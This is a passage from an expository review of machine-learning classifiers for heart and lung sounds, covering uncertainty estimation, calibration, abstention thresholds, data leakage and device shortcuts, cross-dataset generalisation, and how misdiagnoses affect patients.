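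If every network gives a 50 percent chance of a murmur, the average is 50 percent and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half the networks give 95 percent and half give 5 percent, the average is still 50 percent, but the aleatoric part is only 0.29 and the epistemic part is 0.71. The networks disagree because the training data did not determine the answer.

The method can fail for the rarest diseases, because networks trained on the same six patients may all learn the same wrong feature and so give the same wrong answer.

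Elola and colleagues used a simpler measure, the standard deviation of their networks' probabilities, averaged over all of a patient's recordings. It measures disagreement between the networks but not aleatoric uncertainty, since the standard deviation is zero when every network outputs 50 percent.

Training many networks takes a lot of computing. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one. It runs the network repeatedly, randomly switching off some of its connections each time, and uses the spread of the answers as a measure of doubt. *Optimizing Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for On-the-Edge Murmur Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) applies this method to CirCor with three networks of different sizes, intended for small portable devices. Size matters on such devices because 30 runs take about 30 times as much computing as one.

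### Why a high score is not enough

The probability that a network gives to a class depends only on the gaps between its raw scores. With two classes and a gap of $g$, the probability of the higher-scoring class is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

A gap of 2 between the network's two output scores gives 88 percent confidence. Suppose the gap grows in proportion to some measurement of the sound, and 2 is the largest gap in the training data. If an unfamiliar stethoscope produces a recording with three times the measurement that gave that gap, the new gap is 6 and the network is 99.8 percent confident, although it was not trained on any recording like it.

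A high score does not show that the recording is clear either. In the previous section's noise example, a model fitted to clean recordings gave a confidence of 88 percent when the correct figure was 62 percent.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration for Audio-driven Disease Diagnosis* describes a system that estimates uncertainty separately from the class. It measures how far a recording lies from familiar examples in the network's internal representation, so an unfamiliar recording can get both a high class score and high uncertainty.

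### Measuring and repairing calibration

A well-calibrated program is right 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident. To check this, researchers sort its answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

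A low calibration error can be misleading. Suppose a program is 80 percent confident about every recording, and is right about 90 percent of the clean ones and 70 percent of the noisy ones. If half the recordings are noisy, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is too low for the clean recordings and too high for the noisy ones.

The usual repair is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities. Developers choose the $T$ that best fits a separate set of labelled recordings. With two classes and $T = 2$, a confidence of 90 percent falls to 75 percent. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change. A probability of 50 percent also stays the same, so correcting PulmoVec's 50 percent to 27 percent would have required shifting the scores as well as scaling them.

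*Intelligent Cardiac Auscultation for Murmur Detection via Parallel-Attentive Models with Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) combines several of these methods. The system averages 30 random runs of the network and applies temperature scaling. The paper reports calibration error for whole patients instead of short segments, which is more useful because doctors act on the patient's result.

A temperature chosen on clean recordings can be badly wrong on noisy ones. In the bell-curve example, the logarithm of the odds is inversely proportional to the variance of the scores. If noise quadruples the variance, the correct temperature rises from 1 to 4. The table shows what happens if the program answers only when it is at least 88 percent confident:

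| Recordings | Temperature | Patients who get an answer | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 52% | 96% |
| Noisy | 1 | 66% | 76% |
| Noisy | 4 | 7% | 91% |

With the clean temperature, noise makes the program answer more often, because it moves more scores into the range where it used to be safe to answer. With the correct temperature, the program declines to answer for almost everyone, which is appropriate if users want answers this reliable.

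A single temperature chosen on a mixture of clean and noisy recordings makes the system too cautious on the clean ones and too confident on the noisy ones. Developers could instead estimate the noise in each recording and adjust the temperature to match, but that works only for kinds of noise they have tested.

### Ways to abstain

A quality check runs before the classifier and can reject a recording that is silent, clipped or mostly friction noise. It cannot detect that a clearly recorded sound is ambiguous. A confidence threshold, applied after the classifier, can catch ambiguous sounds if the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated.

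To detect an unfamiliar disease or device, a program can compare each recording with its training data and refuse to diagnose any that differs more from that data than, say, 99 percent of ordinary recordings do. It would then refuse about 1 percent of ordinary recordings by mistake. It would also miss many diseases it has no class for, since a disease that produces ordinary crackles looks familiar. A new stethoscope could make every patient's recording look unfamiliar.

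Recording again helps only when the noise is temporary. In the Malawian ward, Hoekstra and colleagues left out about 12 percent of the recordings from the 95 children they analysed. If recordings failed independently at that rate, all six of a child's recordings would fail for only about three children in a million. But five of the 100 children in the study had no usable recordings. Some of the five may have been technical failures, but bad recordings seem to cluster in certain children, so repeating the recording a minute later may not help if the child is still crying.

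The program also has to give its result while the patient is still there. The Malawian system did not work in real time, so the health worker had to judge the quality of each recording without its help.

### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on what an error costs compared with a referral. If a program's answer has a probability $q$ of being wrong, an error costs $C_E$ and a referral costs $C_R$, then answering costs $qC_E$ on average. The program should abstain and refer the patient when

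$$q > \frac{C_R}{C_E}$$

Under the cost rule of the 2022 PhysioNet Challenge, a missed patient costs \$50,000 and a treated one \$10,000, so wrongly clearing a sick patient costs an extra \$40,000. If an expert examination costs \$1,000, the program should clear a patient only if the estimated chance of disease is at most 1,000/40,000, or 2.5 percent.

Poor calibration makes this rule expensive. Suppose a program estimates a 1 percent chance of disease for each of 1,000 patients when the correct figure is 5 percent. It clears them all and misses 50 sick patients, at a cost of \$2.5 million. Referring everyone would cost \$1 million for examinations and \$500,000 for treatment.

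The threshold also depends on how busy the experts are. In the Challenge, an examination costs \$10,000 when a program refers everyone, and at that price the threshold would be 25 percent. A clinic with one overworked cardiologist should therefore accept more risk per patient than a clinic with ten. When noise is the problem, it makes sense to try recording again first, because that costs much less than a referral.

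### The "unknown" patients in the 2022 Challenge

The Challenge is a rare public test that included an explicit label for doubt. According to Reyna and colleagues, one cardiac physiologist listened to each patient's recordings, looked at the waveforms, and chose "unknown" when unsure whether there was a murmur. This label covers 7.6 percent of the data. It records one person's doubt, and another listener might have been unsure about different patients.

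In the Challenge's hypothetical screening process, "unknown" and "present" both sent the patient to an expert. The choice between them affected a team's score but not the patient's care.

McDonald and colleagues explain that the triple weight for "unknown" patients was partly meant to reward programs for recognising when a signal did not allow a confident diagnosis. The weight can favour "unknown" even when that is not the most likely label. If a program gives "absent" a probability of 70 percent, "unknown" 25 percent and "present" 5 percent, the expected gains are in the ratio 0.70 to 0.75 to 0.25, so "unknown" is the best answer.

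Xu, Bao and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Multi-Scale Convolutional Network for Murmurs Detection on PCG Signals*, used a quality filter to prepare the training data for their system, HMS-Net. They cut each recording into 3-second segments and calculated how much of the energy below 1,000 Hz lay between 20 and 200 Hz, where normal heart sounds are. If the share was 30 percent or less, they relabelled the segment "unknown". HMS-Net then labelled a whole recording "unknown" only if it gave that answer for more than 80 percent of it.

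The filter is simple and sensible, but it can accept low-pitched handling noise and could reject an unusually loud, high-pitched murmur. Xu and colleagues report that relabelling raised accuracy on segments by 5 to 6 percentage points. If they relabelled the test segments in the same way, some of that gain may only reflect the network learning the filter's rule.

In its best test group, HMS-Net recognised 94.85 percent of patients without a murmur, 85.0 percent of those with one, and 53.84 percent of the "unknown" patients. The percentages imply that it recognised 7 of 13 "unknown" patients, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 25 to 81 percent.

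HMS-Net's any-site rule can also hide uncertainty. When Ladislaus and colleagues tested their rebuilt version on clean recordings, this rule gave a weighted score 2.9 points higher than a majority vote. With artificial clicks in 5 percent of the signal, the gap grew to 16.8 points. They attribute the growth to segments of the same recording being classified differently. A program could abstain when segments conflict, but HMS-Net's rule often produces a confident "present" instead.

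Summerton, Wood and colleagues, in *Two-stage Classification for Detecting Murmurs from Phonocardiograms Using Deep and Expert Features*, assumed that at least some "unknown" labels came from poor audio. They trained a separate detector on measures of sound quality and ran it before their murmur models, accepting its "unknown" label only when it was more than 90 percent confident. This threshold is very strict, because if the only alternative is "absent", the Challenge's weights favour "unknown" once its probability exceeds 25 percent. The team chose its settings by searching for the best Challenge score, so the high threshold may mean that the detector's probabilities were too high. The complete system scored 0.737 on the hidden validation set.

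Wang, Fan and colleagues trained their murmur network without an "unknown" class. One network finds the heartbeats and rejects noisy stretches. A second examines the five clearest beats and decides whether a murmur is "present" or "absent", and the system reports "unknown" if this decision is too uncertain. On patients held out from the public data, the F1 was 0.88 for "present", 0.67 for "absent" and 0.26 for "unknown". The weighted score fell from 0.766 on these patients to 0.609 on the hidden test set.

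The design may partly explain the poor result for "unknown". If the physiologist was unsure because most of a recording was noisy, the system could still find five clear beats and give a definite answer. That answer might be right, but it would count as an error.

These results show that a program can detect murmurs well and still be poor at predicting when an expert will be unsure. They are not enough to conclude that explicit uncertainty estimates are worse than quality filters, because the systems differed in many other ways and were tested on very few "unknown" patients.

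### StethoLM

Newer systems can describe a recording in words, which makes it easier both to express doubt and to hide it. *StethoLM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) connects a network that processes chest sounds to MedGemma, a medical language model. Users can ask StethoLM whether a sound is normal, what disease might explain it, or how two recordings differ.

StethoLM's developers trained and tested it on 77,027 pairs of instructions and answers, which language models such as GPT-4o generated from the labels of existing recordings. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each of its answers agreed with the reference. By this measure, StethoLM was right 47.8 percent of the time on the datasets it had trained on. It did best at simple classification (66.4 percent) and worst at listing possible diagnoses (30.6 percent).

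On four new datasets, the system's accuracy fell to 25.2 percent, but a measure of how closely its wording matched the reference answers fell only from 71.8 to 64.8 percent. Its answers still read like competent medical reports, so a user could not have told from the style that they were far less reliable.

The developers then removed the audio. MedGemma on its own had mostly declined to answer without a recording, and so scored 2.8 percent. StethoLM still gave clinical answers and was right 28.5 percent of the time. With a randomly chosen recording in place of the correct one, it was right 31.9 percent of the time.

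StethoLM could get more than half of its usual score without the patient's audio. Some questions reveal much of the answer, such as one that asks for the reasoning behind a diagnosis of asthma, and common answers will often be right by chance. The correct audio added 19 percentage points, so the model was using the sound, but it answered whether or not it was given any.

Wang and colleagues warn that a failed sensor could produce a plausible but wrong report, and they recommend that clinicians review everything the model writes. A simple check for silence would catch a dead microphone but not a file from the wrong patient.

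They also tried to make the model's confidence depend on audio quality. Extra training rewarded it for giving the same response a higher probability with clean audio than with degraded audio. The model learned to do so in 71 percent of cases, but its test accuracy fell slightly, to 45.9 percent. The method makes an answer less likely when the audio is poor, but it does not teach the model to decline.

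### Patients who are hard to record

Abstention can make software look more accurate by excluding difficult patients. Suppose a program is right for 90 percent of 800 calm children and 70 percent of 200 crying ones, or 86 percent overall. If it gives no answer for the crying children, its accuracy on the rest is 90 percent, but it gives a correct answer for 720 children instead of 860.

Excluding crying children matters more if sick children cry more often than healthy ones. Suppose a system gives no answer for the 200 children who cry in a group of 1,000. If 25 percent of the crying children and 10 percent of the calm ones are ill, 50 of the 130 sick children get no answer.

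The Malawian study shows how much leaving out recordings can change a published figure, although there the physicians chose which ones to leave out. The program agreed with the physicians on 413 of the 497 usable recordings, or 83 percent. Those 413 are 73 percent of all 566 recordings from the 95 children analysed, and 69 percent of the 600 that the researchers would have had from all 100 children. The five excluded children did not differ measurably from the others in age, history or symptoms, but five is too few to rule out an important difference.

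Some datasets remove difficult cases before anyone tests a program. Akbasli and Serin note that physicians annotated only the SPRSound recordings with adequate signal quality. *A machine learning approach to the development and prospective evaluation*, a study of children at a Seoul clinic, kept a clip only if two physicians agreed on its label. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the ambiguous sounds on which a program most needs to abstain, so a test on the remaining clips cannot show whether it would.

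The objection is a good reason to count refusals, but it only weakly supports forcing the program to answer. In the example, the program would be wrong about 60 of the 200 crying children, and parents could not tell whether their child was one of them. If a refusal leads to a doctor examining the child, the crying children are better off without the program's guess. If the nearest doctor is a day's journey away, many of them may never be examined, and a result that is right 70 percent of the time could be better than none.

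Researchers should report the share of patients who get no answer, with separate figures for infants and other groups who are hard to record. They should also report what happens next to everyone who gets no answer. Programs should be compared at the same refusal rate, because almost any program whose confidence partly predicts whether it is right can raise its accuracy by answering less often.

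## How flawed testing hides these errors

Papers on chest sounds often report accuracies above 95 percent, even though crackles are hard to recognise, different diseases share sounds and many recordings are noisy. One reason is that a model can score well on a test without detecting the disease if the recordings contain another clue to the answer, such as the sound of a particular patient's chest or the hiss of a particular microphone. Researchers call this kind of clue a shortcut: it predicts the label in one dataset but isn't a sign of the disease.

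### The same patient in training and test

*Benchmarking of eight recurrent neural network variants*, which describes the HF_Lung collection of lung sounds, notes that one patient's breaths sound similar at different places on the chest and over short intervals. Its developers therefore kept all recordings from the same day in the same set. Dividing recordings at random instead puts many patients in both the training and test sets, so the model can answer by recognising the patient.

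Recognising the patient helps a model most when it is predicting a diagnosis, because all of a patient's recordings usually have the same one. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 60 percent of new patients, but in a random split it recognises the patient in nine out of ten test recordings. Its measured accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 96 percent. Recognising the patient helps less with sound labels, which vary from breath to breath. If 60 percent of a patient's breaths are normal and 40 percent contain crackles, a model that recognises the patient and always gives the more common label is right only 60 percent of the time.

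Pessoa, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Diagnosis of Respiratory Diseases from Respiratory Sounds*, measured the effect by repeating a 2021 study by Fraiwan and colleagues. That study had combined ICBHI with the KAUH collection from Jordan and reported recognising at least 95.6 percent of the recordings in every class. It did not say whether it had kept each patient's recordings together. Pessoa and colleagues trained the same kind of network twice, first with recordings divided at random and then with patients separated. The table gives the share of each class that the network recognised:

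| Diagnosis | Original study | Repeat, patients shared | Repeat, patients separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 98.8% | 98.3% | 77.6% |
| COPD | 99.0% | 96.3% | 68.1% |
| Asthma | 95.6% | 87.9% | 37.0% |
| Heart failure | 100% | 78.5% | 48.2% |
| Pneumonia | 98.8% | 23.2% | 27.1% |
| Bronchiectasis | 100% | 15.0% | 21.3% |

Overall accuracy fell from 83.5 to 64.5 percent. The results for each class imply a similar drop, from about 81 to about 59 percent. Always answering "COPD" would have been right 54 percent of the time.

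Shared patients do not fully explain the original results, because even with them the repeat did much worse on pneumonia and bronchiectasis. Pessoa and colleagues also note that the original study left out ten ICBHI patients without explanation.

The gap can be even larger. The review *Deep learning-based lung sound analysis for intelligent stethoscope* lists a study of 198 patients in which the average of sensitivity and specificity was 97.2 percent when the training and test sets shared patients and 41.4 percent when they did not. The same problem affects other kinds of medical audio. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) reports a test on voice recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease, in which the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.69 when the only change was to keep all of each person's recordings in either the training set or the test set.

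Pham, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *CNN-MoE based framework for classification of respiratory anomalies and lung disease detection*, tested their system on ICBHI with and without separating patients between the training and test sets. With patients separated, it scored lower at classifying both sounds and diseases, but its disease scores stayed above 84 percent. The disease tasks were broad, such as sorting recordings into healthy, chronic disease and other disease. Healthy people in ICBHI are 12 years old on average and COPD patients 69, so even with patients separated, a model could do well by telling children's chests from those of older adults.

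### Duplicate heart recordings

The PhysioNet 2016 collection labels heart recordings as normal or abnormal. *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier* (Khan, Islam and Iqbal, 2026) found that all 301 recordings in the collection's official validation set were also in the training set. A network can therefore get a perfect validation score by memorising these recordings.

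*An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification* (Al Tawil, Bin Sheeha and Aburub, 2026) reports that several networks reached 100 percent accuracy when duplicates were not removed and patients were not separated between training and test data. With both safeguards, the best network was 93.4 percent accurate, while always answering "normal" would have been about 80 percent accurate.

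Even the 93.4 percent may be too high. Al Tawil and colleagues describe their split as patient-independent. But Khan and colleagues say the public files do not identify patients, so they could guarantee only that no recording was in both sets.

### The recording device as a clue

A patient-level split also does not remove clues that many patients share, such as the recording device. Each device picks up some frequencies better than others and adds its own background noise, and both effects appear in every spectrogram made from its recordings. If a hospital uses one device mainly for its sickest patients, a network can reduce its training error by learning to recognise the device.

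Kontogiannis and colleagues found that one of the four devices used for ICBHI, the AKG C417L microphone, supplied 63 percent of all breaths and over 80 percent of those labelled "crackle". By these figures, at least 34 percent of the breaths from this microphone had that label, compared with at most 15 percent of those from the other devices. A program that labelled every breath from this microphone "crackle" would find at least 80 percent of the crackle breaths and correctly reject about 43 percent of the others. It would average about 62 percent on these two measures without using the lung sounds.

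It is also hard to separate the effect of a device from differences between patients, because only four of the 126 patients were recorded with more than one device. The training set includes 594 breaths recorded with the Littmann Classic II SE stethoscope, but the official test set has none, so the test does not measure how well a model works with that stethoscope.

The recording's location on the chest is another clue to a breath's label. Breaths recorded at the windpipe were 71 percent normal, and the odds of crackles were two to four times as high on the back. This difference is partly medical, since disease deep in the lungs is easier to hear on the back than at the throat. But a model could use the location to guess the label of a breath in which it detected no crackle.

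Heart sound collections have similar clues. Several research groups contributed recordings to PhysioNet 2016, using different stethoscopes on different kinds of patients. According to counts in *Heart Sound Classification Considering Additive Noise and Convolutional Distortion* (2021), 71 percent of one group's recordings, made with a Meditron stethoscope, were abnormal, compared with 21 percent of another group's, made with a Littmann E4000. Khan and colleagues found that the source group alone predicted a recording's label with an AUC of 0.79.

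One experiment showed how readily a network uses an easy clue. The network received each heart recording as both a waveform and a spectrogram, one of which contained an artificial clue that strongly indicated the label. When the researchers moved the clue from one form to the other, the network could switch to relying on the form that contained it.

### Giving the model the device and recording site

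Instead of leaving the network to infer the device, developers can tell it. Kontogiannis and colleagues gave their network the device and recording site, along with the patient's age, body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) and the length of the breath. The network used this information to adjust each internal measurement $z$ of the sound:

$$z' = \gamma z + \beta$$

It learned how $\gamma$ and $\beta$ should depend on the information. For example, if a microphone exaggerates high frequencies, a smaller $\gamma$ can reduce the measurements that respond to them.

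Adding information about the device, the site and the patient raised the ICBHI Score from 60.2 to 64.1 in the best version, which learned separate adjustments for each. Simply adding the information at the network's last step raised the Score only to 61.2. The best version's Score varied by about 1.2 points between training runs, so the 3.9-point improvement is probably real.

It is less clear why the Score improved. The network may have corrected for each microphone's sound, which would help it detect crackles. It may also have learned that crackles are more common in recordings from the AKG microphone, which would help only where the same pattern holds. Either could raise the Score on the official test, because it uses the same devices as the training data. The test also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the device and site and how much from the patient data. The network would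 have no learned adjustment for a hospital that used a fifth device.

### Results by equipment, sex and body mass

An average score can hide poor results for some groups of patients. In *Classification of Adventitious Respiratory Sound Events*, Fernandes, Rocha and colleagues divided the ICBHI test results by device, sex and BMI. In separate tasks, their networks had to distinguish pre-marked crackles or pre-marked wheezes from randomly chosen pieces of other sound.

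| Group | Crackles: F1 | Crackles: AUC | Wheezes: F1 | Wheezes: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKG C417L microphone | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Meditron stethoscope | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Littmann 3200 stethoscope | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Male patients | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Female patients | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| BMI below 25 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| BMI 25 to 30 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
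| BMI above 30 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The network seems much worse at recognising crackles in female patients than in male patients when measured by F1, but slightly better when measured by AUC. F1 depends on how common crackles are in the test. They made up 69 percent of the test sounds from male patients and 25 percent from female patients. A model with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 75 percent in both groups would have an F1 of 0.89 for males and 0.68 for females, close to the published results. The AKG microphone's high F1 for crackles has the same explanation.

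For wheezes, the network did worse on female patients by both measures. But their test recordings contained only 30 wheezes, compared with 682 for male patients, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The poor wheeze result for the Littmann 3200 is easier to explain, because the training data included only five recordings from it, with 28 wheezes. The amount of training data does not explain all the differences between devices, though. The network recognised wheezes better on the Meditron than on the AKG microphone, even though the training data included four times as many wheezes from the AKG.

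The results don't get steadily worse as BMI rises, so they don't show that thicker chest walls cause more errors. The groups also differ in devices and diseases, and this analysis can't separate the effects of those differences from the effects of sex or body mass.

### Moving to another collection

*Lungmix* reports how the same type of network performed when researchers trained it on each of three lung collections and tested it on all of them. The table gives the Score on the four ICBHI labels:

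| Training data | Tested on ICBHI | Tested on SPRSound | Tested on HF_Lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBHI | 52.9 | 65.5 | 61.7 |
| SPRSound | 48.9 | 80.4 | 59.3 |
| HF_Lung | 58.2 | 62.2 | 75.3 |

The network trained on SPRSound lost more than 31 points when tested on ICBHI, where it did slightly worse than a program that labels every breath normal. Some of the loss occurred because ICBHI is difficult for every network. Even the one trained on it scored only 52.9.

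That figure is well below the published ICBHI Scores, partly because the researchers chose the version of each network that did best on the three test sets combined. Choosing with test data may also have inflated the results on unfamiliar collections.

To address this, the researchers blended pairs of recordings during training so that the network would encounter more varied sounds. On the combined test data, blending raised the Score from 68.6 to 72.1 for the network trained on HF_Lung but lowered it from 62.5 to 59.9 for the one trained on SPRSound.

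Al Tawil and colleagues took two heart sound networks trained on the PhysioNet 2016 dataset and tested them on another dataset, CirCor, without further training. Both labelled more than 90 percent of the recordings abnormal, and their average of sensitivity and specificity was 51 percent, about the same as guessing. The test was partly unfair, because "abnormal" means a diagnosed heart condition in PhysioNet 2016, while the CirCor labels recorded whether a murmur was audible. But when the researchers retrained the better network on CirCor, its AUC was still only 0.76, compared with about 0.97 on PhysioNet 2016, and it missed two thirds of the murmurs.

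### From stethoscope to smartphone

Jeong, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *iMedic*, compared devices on the same patients. They recorded 707 young children at a Seoul hospital with an electronic stethoscope, and then immediately recorded 195 of them again with an iPhone 13 at the same four places. Two clinicians removed recordings with too much noise. The table gives results for telling normal from abnormal sounds:

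| Training data | Test data | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stethoscope | Stethoscope | 88% | 87% |
| Stethoscope | Phone | 86% | 69% |
| Phone | Phone | 76% | 85% |
| Both | Phone | 79% | 92% |
| Both, with MixStyle | Phone | 83% | 90% |

The network trained on stethoscope recordings still detected most abnormal sounds in phone recordings, but the share of normal recordings it wrongly flagged rose from 13 to 31 percent. Training on recordings from both devices largely solved this problem.

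MixStyle is a method for making a network less dependent on the recording device. It takes two recordings with the same label from different devices and swaps the average and spread of their frequency features, so the network has to recognise an abnormal sound with either device's characteristics. MixStyle raised the average of sensitivity and specificity from 85.4 to 86.9 percent, but this average varied by more than 3 points between test groups, so the benefit is uncertain.

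The researchers split the recordings at random, balancing normal and abnormal sounds, and they do not mention separating the training and test data by patient. A child in the phone test could therefore have had stethoscope recordings in the training data. The results might be worse for new children, and worse again on other phones, because all the phone recordings came from one model of phone.

### How retraining erases earlier learning

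When a hospital buys a new stethoscope, developers can retrain the software on recordings from it. If privacy rules prevent them from keeping the old recordings, they have to train on the new ones alone. This changes the weights that the network used for the old devices and can cause catastrophic forgetting, where the network becomes worse at recognising sounds from those devices.

Li and Tu (2026), in *APRIL*, trained a network on the four ICBHI devices one after another, ending with the AKG microphone. On the three earlier devices, its final Score averaged 15.6 points below its best. When they reversed the order, the loss was only 4.4 points. The AKG microphone supplied most of the data, so training on it last probably changed the weights most. When they retrained on SPRSound year by year, the loss was 8.6 points.

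Their remedy, APRIL, keeps the main network fixed and trains a small set of extra weights for each device, called an expert. A new expert starts as a copy of the previous one, and the earlier experts never change. To choose an expert for a recording, the system compares the recording with stored summaries of each device's sounds and picks the two closest matches. It then gives each of the two a score:

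$$S_j = \log q_j + a c_j$$

Here $q_j$ measures how well the recording matches device $j$, as a share of the total for both devices, and $c_j$ is the expert's confidence, from 0 to 1. The weight $a$ is close to 1 when the two devices match about equally well, and smaller when one clearly matches better.

Suppose the first device has a match of 0.55 and its expert has a confidence of 0.2, while the second device has a match of 0.45 and its expert has a confidence of 0.6. If no other device matches, $a$ is 0.9. The scores are −0.42 and −0.26, so the system uses the second expert, although its device is a slightly worse match.

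With APRIL, the average loss on earlier devices fell from 15.6 to 0.4 points. Its final Score, averaged over the four devices, was 64.4, compared with 54.6 for ordinary retraining and 63.9 for a network trained on all the devices at once. With all the test breaths pooled, APRIL scored 61.4 and the network trained on all the devices scored 62.3, so APRIL does almost as well as keeping all the old recordings and training on everything.

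The system does not solve the problem of an unfamiliar device. It would send recordings from a new stethoscope to the expert for a familiar device that sounded similar, and that expert could be wrong with high confidence. Li and Tu properly kept training and test patients separate, but they tested only on devices in the training data.

### A comparison with tuberculosis coughs

In *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) tested for shortcuts more thoroughly than most stethoscope studies do. They trained models to detect tuberculosis from coughs in one of three collections and tested them on the others, with no patient in both the training and test data. Cough recordings differ from stethoscope recordings because a microphone picks up a cough through the air, and a cough is much louder than a breath heard through the chest wall.

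One study's best model, a neural network trained on coughs from Zambia, had an AUC of 0.76 on other Zambian patients. The AUC fell to 0.63 on spontaneous coughs from Kenya and 0.58 on CODA, a collection from several countries. It was 0.74 on Kenyan coughs produced on request. The Zambian patients had also coughed on request, so the type of cough may explain part of the drop.

For comparison, the researchers trained a simple model on age, sex, HIV status, symptoms and similar information, without sound. Its AUC was 0.75 in Zambia, 0.65 in Kenya and 0.66 on CODA. The patients differed between collections for this model too, but its AUC fell less than the sound model's on CODA and on the spontaneous Kenyan coughs. This suggests that differences in recording caused much of the sound model's decline.

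CODA provides more direct evidence of a shortcut. The countries in CODA used different phones and had different rates of tuberculosis. When a country's tuberculosis rate was 10 percentage points higher, a copy of a leading competition model gave people without the disease an average probability of tuberculosis about 12 points higher. The model was apparently recognising the country or its phones. When the researchers limited the high frequencies, cut out the coughs more precisely and balanced the training data by country, this difference fell to about 3 points. They also changed the network at the same time, so it is unclear which change helped most.

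In the Zambian data, several devices recorded the same coughs at the same time, which isolates the effect of the device. Models usually did worse on a device they had not trained on. On recordings from a professional audio recorder, models trained on a single phone had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.73, and one trained on all three phones had an AUC of 0.73. The gain over the best single phone was tiny, but developers cannot know in advance which phone will transfer best.

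### Checks that expose the faults

Developers should keep each patient's recordings in one set and search for duplicate files before dividing the data. Al Tawil and colleagues did this by calculating a code from the audio in each file and removing files with the same code. The method finds exact copies even if their names differ, but it can't detect that two different recordings came from the same patient.

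Developers can check whether a model relies on clues other than lung or heart sounds by training simple models without the sounds. One can use age and sex, another the device and recording site, and a third the length of each sound event. If the full model barely beats these, it may have learned little from the sound, as was the case with PulmoVec's disease predictions. Reporting results separately for each device also helps, because a model can't use the device to tell sick patients from healthy ones when all the recordings come from the same device.

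Results for each class show which patients an average leaves out, such as those with pneumonia in the test by Pessoa and colleagues. Researchers should report sensitivity and specificity as well as F1, especially when they compare groups of patients.

Data from another hospital are the most demanding test because the patients, devices, rooms and staff all change at once. The hospitals must define the labels in the same way, or differences in definition will look like model errors. Even then, a poor result does not show which change caused it. To find out whether the device is responsible, researchers can record the same patients on the old and new devices, as in the Seoul and Zambian studies. Any drop in accuracy must then come from the device or the way people used it, because the patients and their diseases are the same.

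## What the errors mean for patients

How much a wrong result harms a patient depends on the software and on what the clinic does next. A doctor may ignore the result, correct it with another test, or treat the wrong disease because of it.

### From a wrong result to a wrong decision

If software reports no murmur in a 70-year-old whose aortic valve is narrowed, the doctor may skip the heart ultrasound that would have shown the narrowing, and may blame later breathlessness on age. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases*, a review of software that reads ECGs, warns of this kind of false reassurance. The delay can harm the patient, because doctors can treat the valve before symptoms begin. According to the review *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, early treatment in the EARLY-TAVR trial led to a lower combined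 rate of deaths, strokes and unplanned hospital stays for heart problems than watching and waiting.

An ultrasound scan usually corrects a false alarm, but the patient has to wait for it and may worry in the meantime. The scan also takes up an appointment that someone else may need. Doctors rarely scan patients whose recordings the software labeled normal, so missed cases can stay hidden for years.

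Errors in diagnosing lung disease can directly affect treatment, because doctors often start antibiotics for suspected pneumonia without a confirming test. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 children, 200 of them with pneumonia, and gives antibiotics only to those the software identifies as having the disease. If the software is as accurate as DeepBreath was in new countries (47 percent sensitivity, 84 percent specificity), the clinic will leave 106 of the 200 untreated and give unneeded antibiotics to 128 of the others. Unneeded antibiotics can cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. If the real problem is heart failure, they also don't treat the fluid in the lungs.

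A careful doctor would use the result differently. If $p$ is the probability of pneumonia, $B$ the benefit of antibiotics to a child who has it, and $H$ the harm to a child who doesn't, treatment is worthwhile when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{H}{B}$$

If the benefit of treating a child who has pneumonia is nine times the harm of treating one who doesn't, the doctor should treat any child whose chance of pneumonia is above 10 percent. In the example, the chance is 20 percent before the recording, 42 percent after a positive result and 14 percent after a negative one. The doctor should treat the child either way, so the result should not change the decision. The software does harm only if the doctor takes "no pneumonia" literally and leaves the child untreated.

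### Valve disease in 357 patients

*Artificial-intelligence-enabled digital stethoscope improves point-of-care screening* (Rancier, Israel and colleagues, 2026) compared software with doctors on the same 357 patients, all at least 50 years old and at risk of heart disease. Primary care doctors listened with ordinary stethoscopes, while study coordinators made digital recordings for Eko's software to analyse. The reference standard combined a heart ultrasound with expert judgements of whether each recording contained an audible murmur.

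The published percentages fit 13 patients with disease and 344 without. The counts and 95 percent confidence intervals below follow from those numbers:

| | Doctors with ordinary stethoscopes | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 46.2% (6 of 13) | 92.3% (12 of 13) |
| Confidence interval | 19 to 75% | 64 to 99.8% |
| Specificity | 95.6% (329 of 344) | 86.9% (299 of 344) |
| Confidence interval | 93 to 98% | 83 to 90% |

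The software probably found more cases than the doctors, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. Rancier and colleagues report a p-value of 0.01 for the difference in sensitivity, using a test meant for two separate groups of patients. A test for paired results would compare only the patients on whom the two methods disagreed. If the software found all six of the doctors' cases and six more, the p-value would be 0.03. If it missed one of the doctors' cases and found seven others, the p-value would be 0.07.

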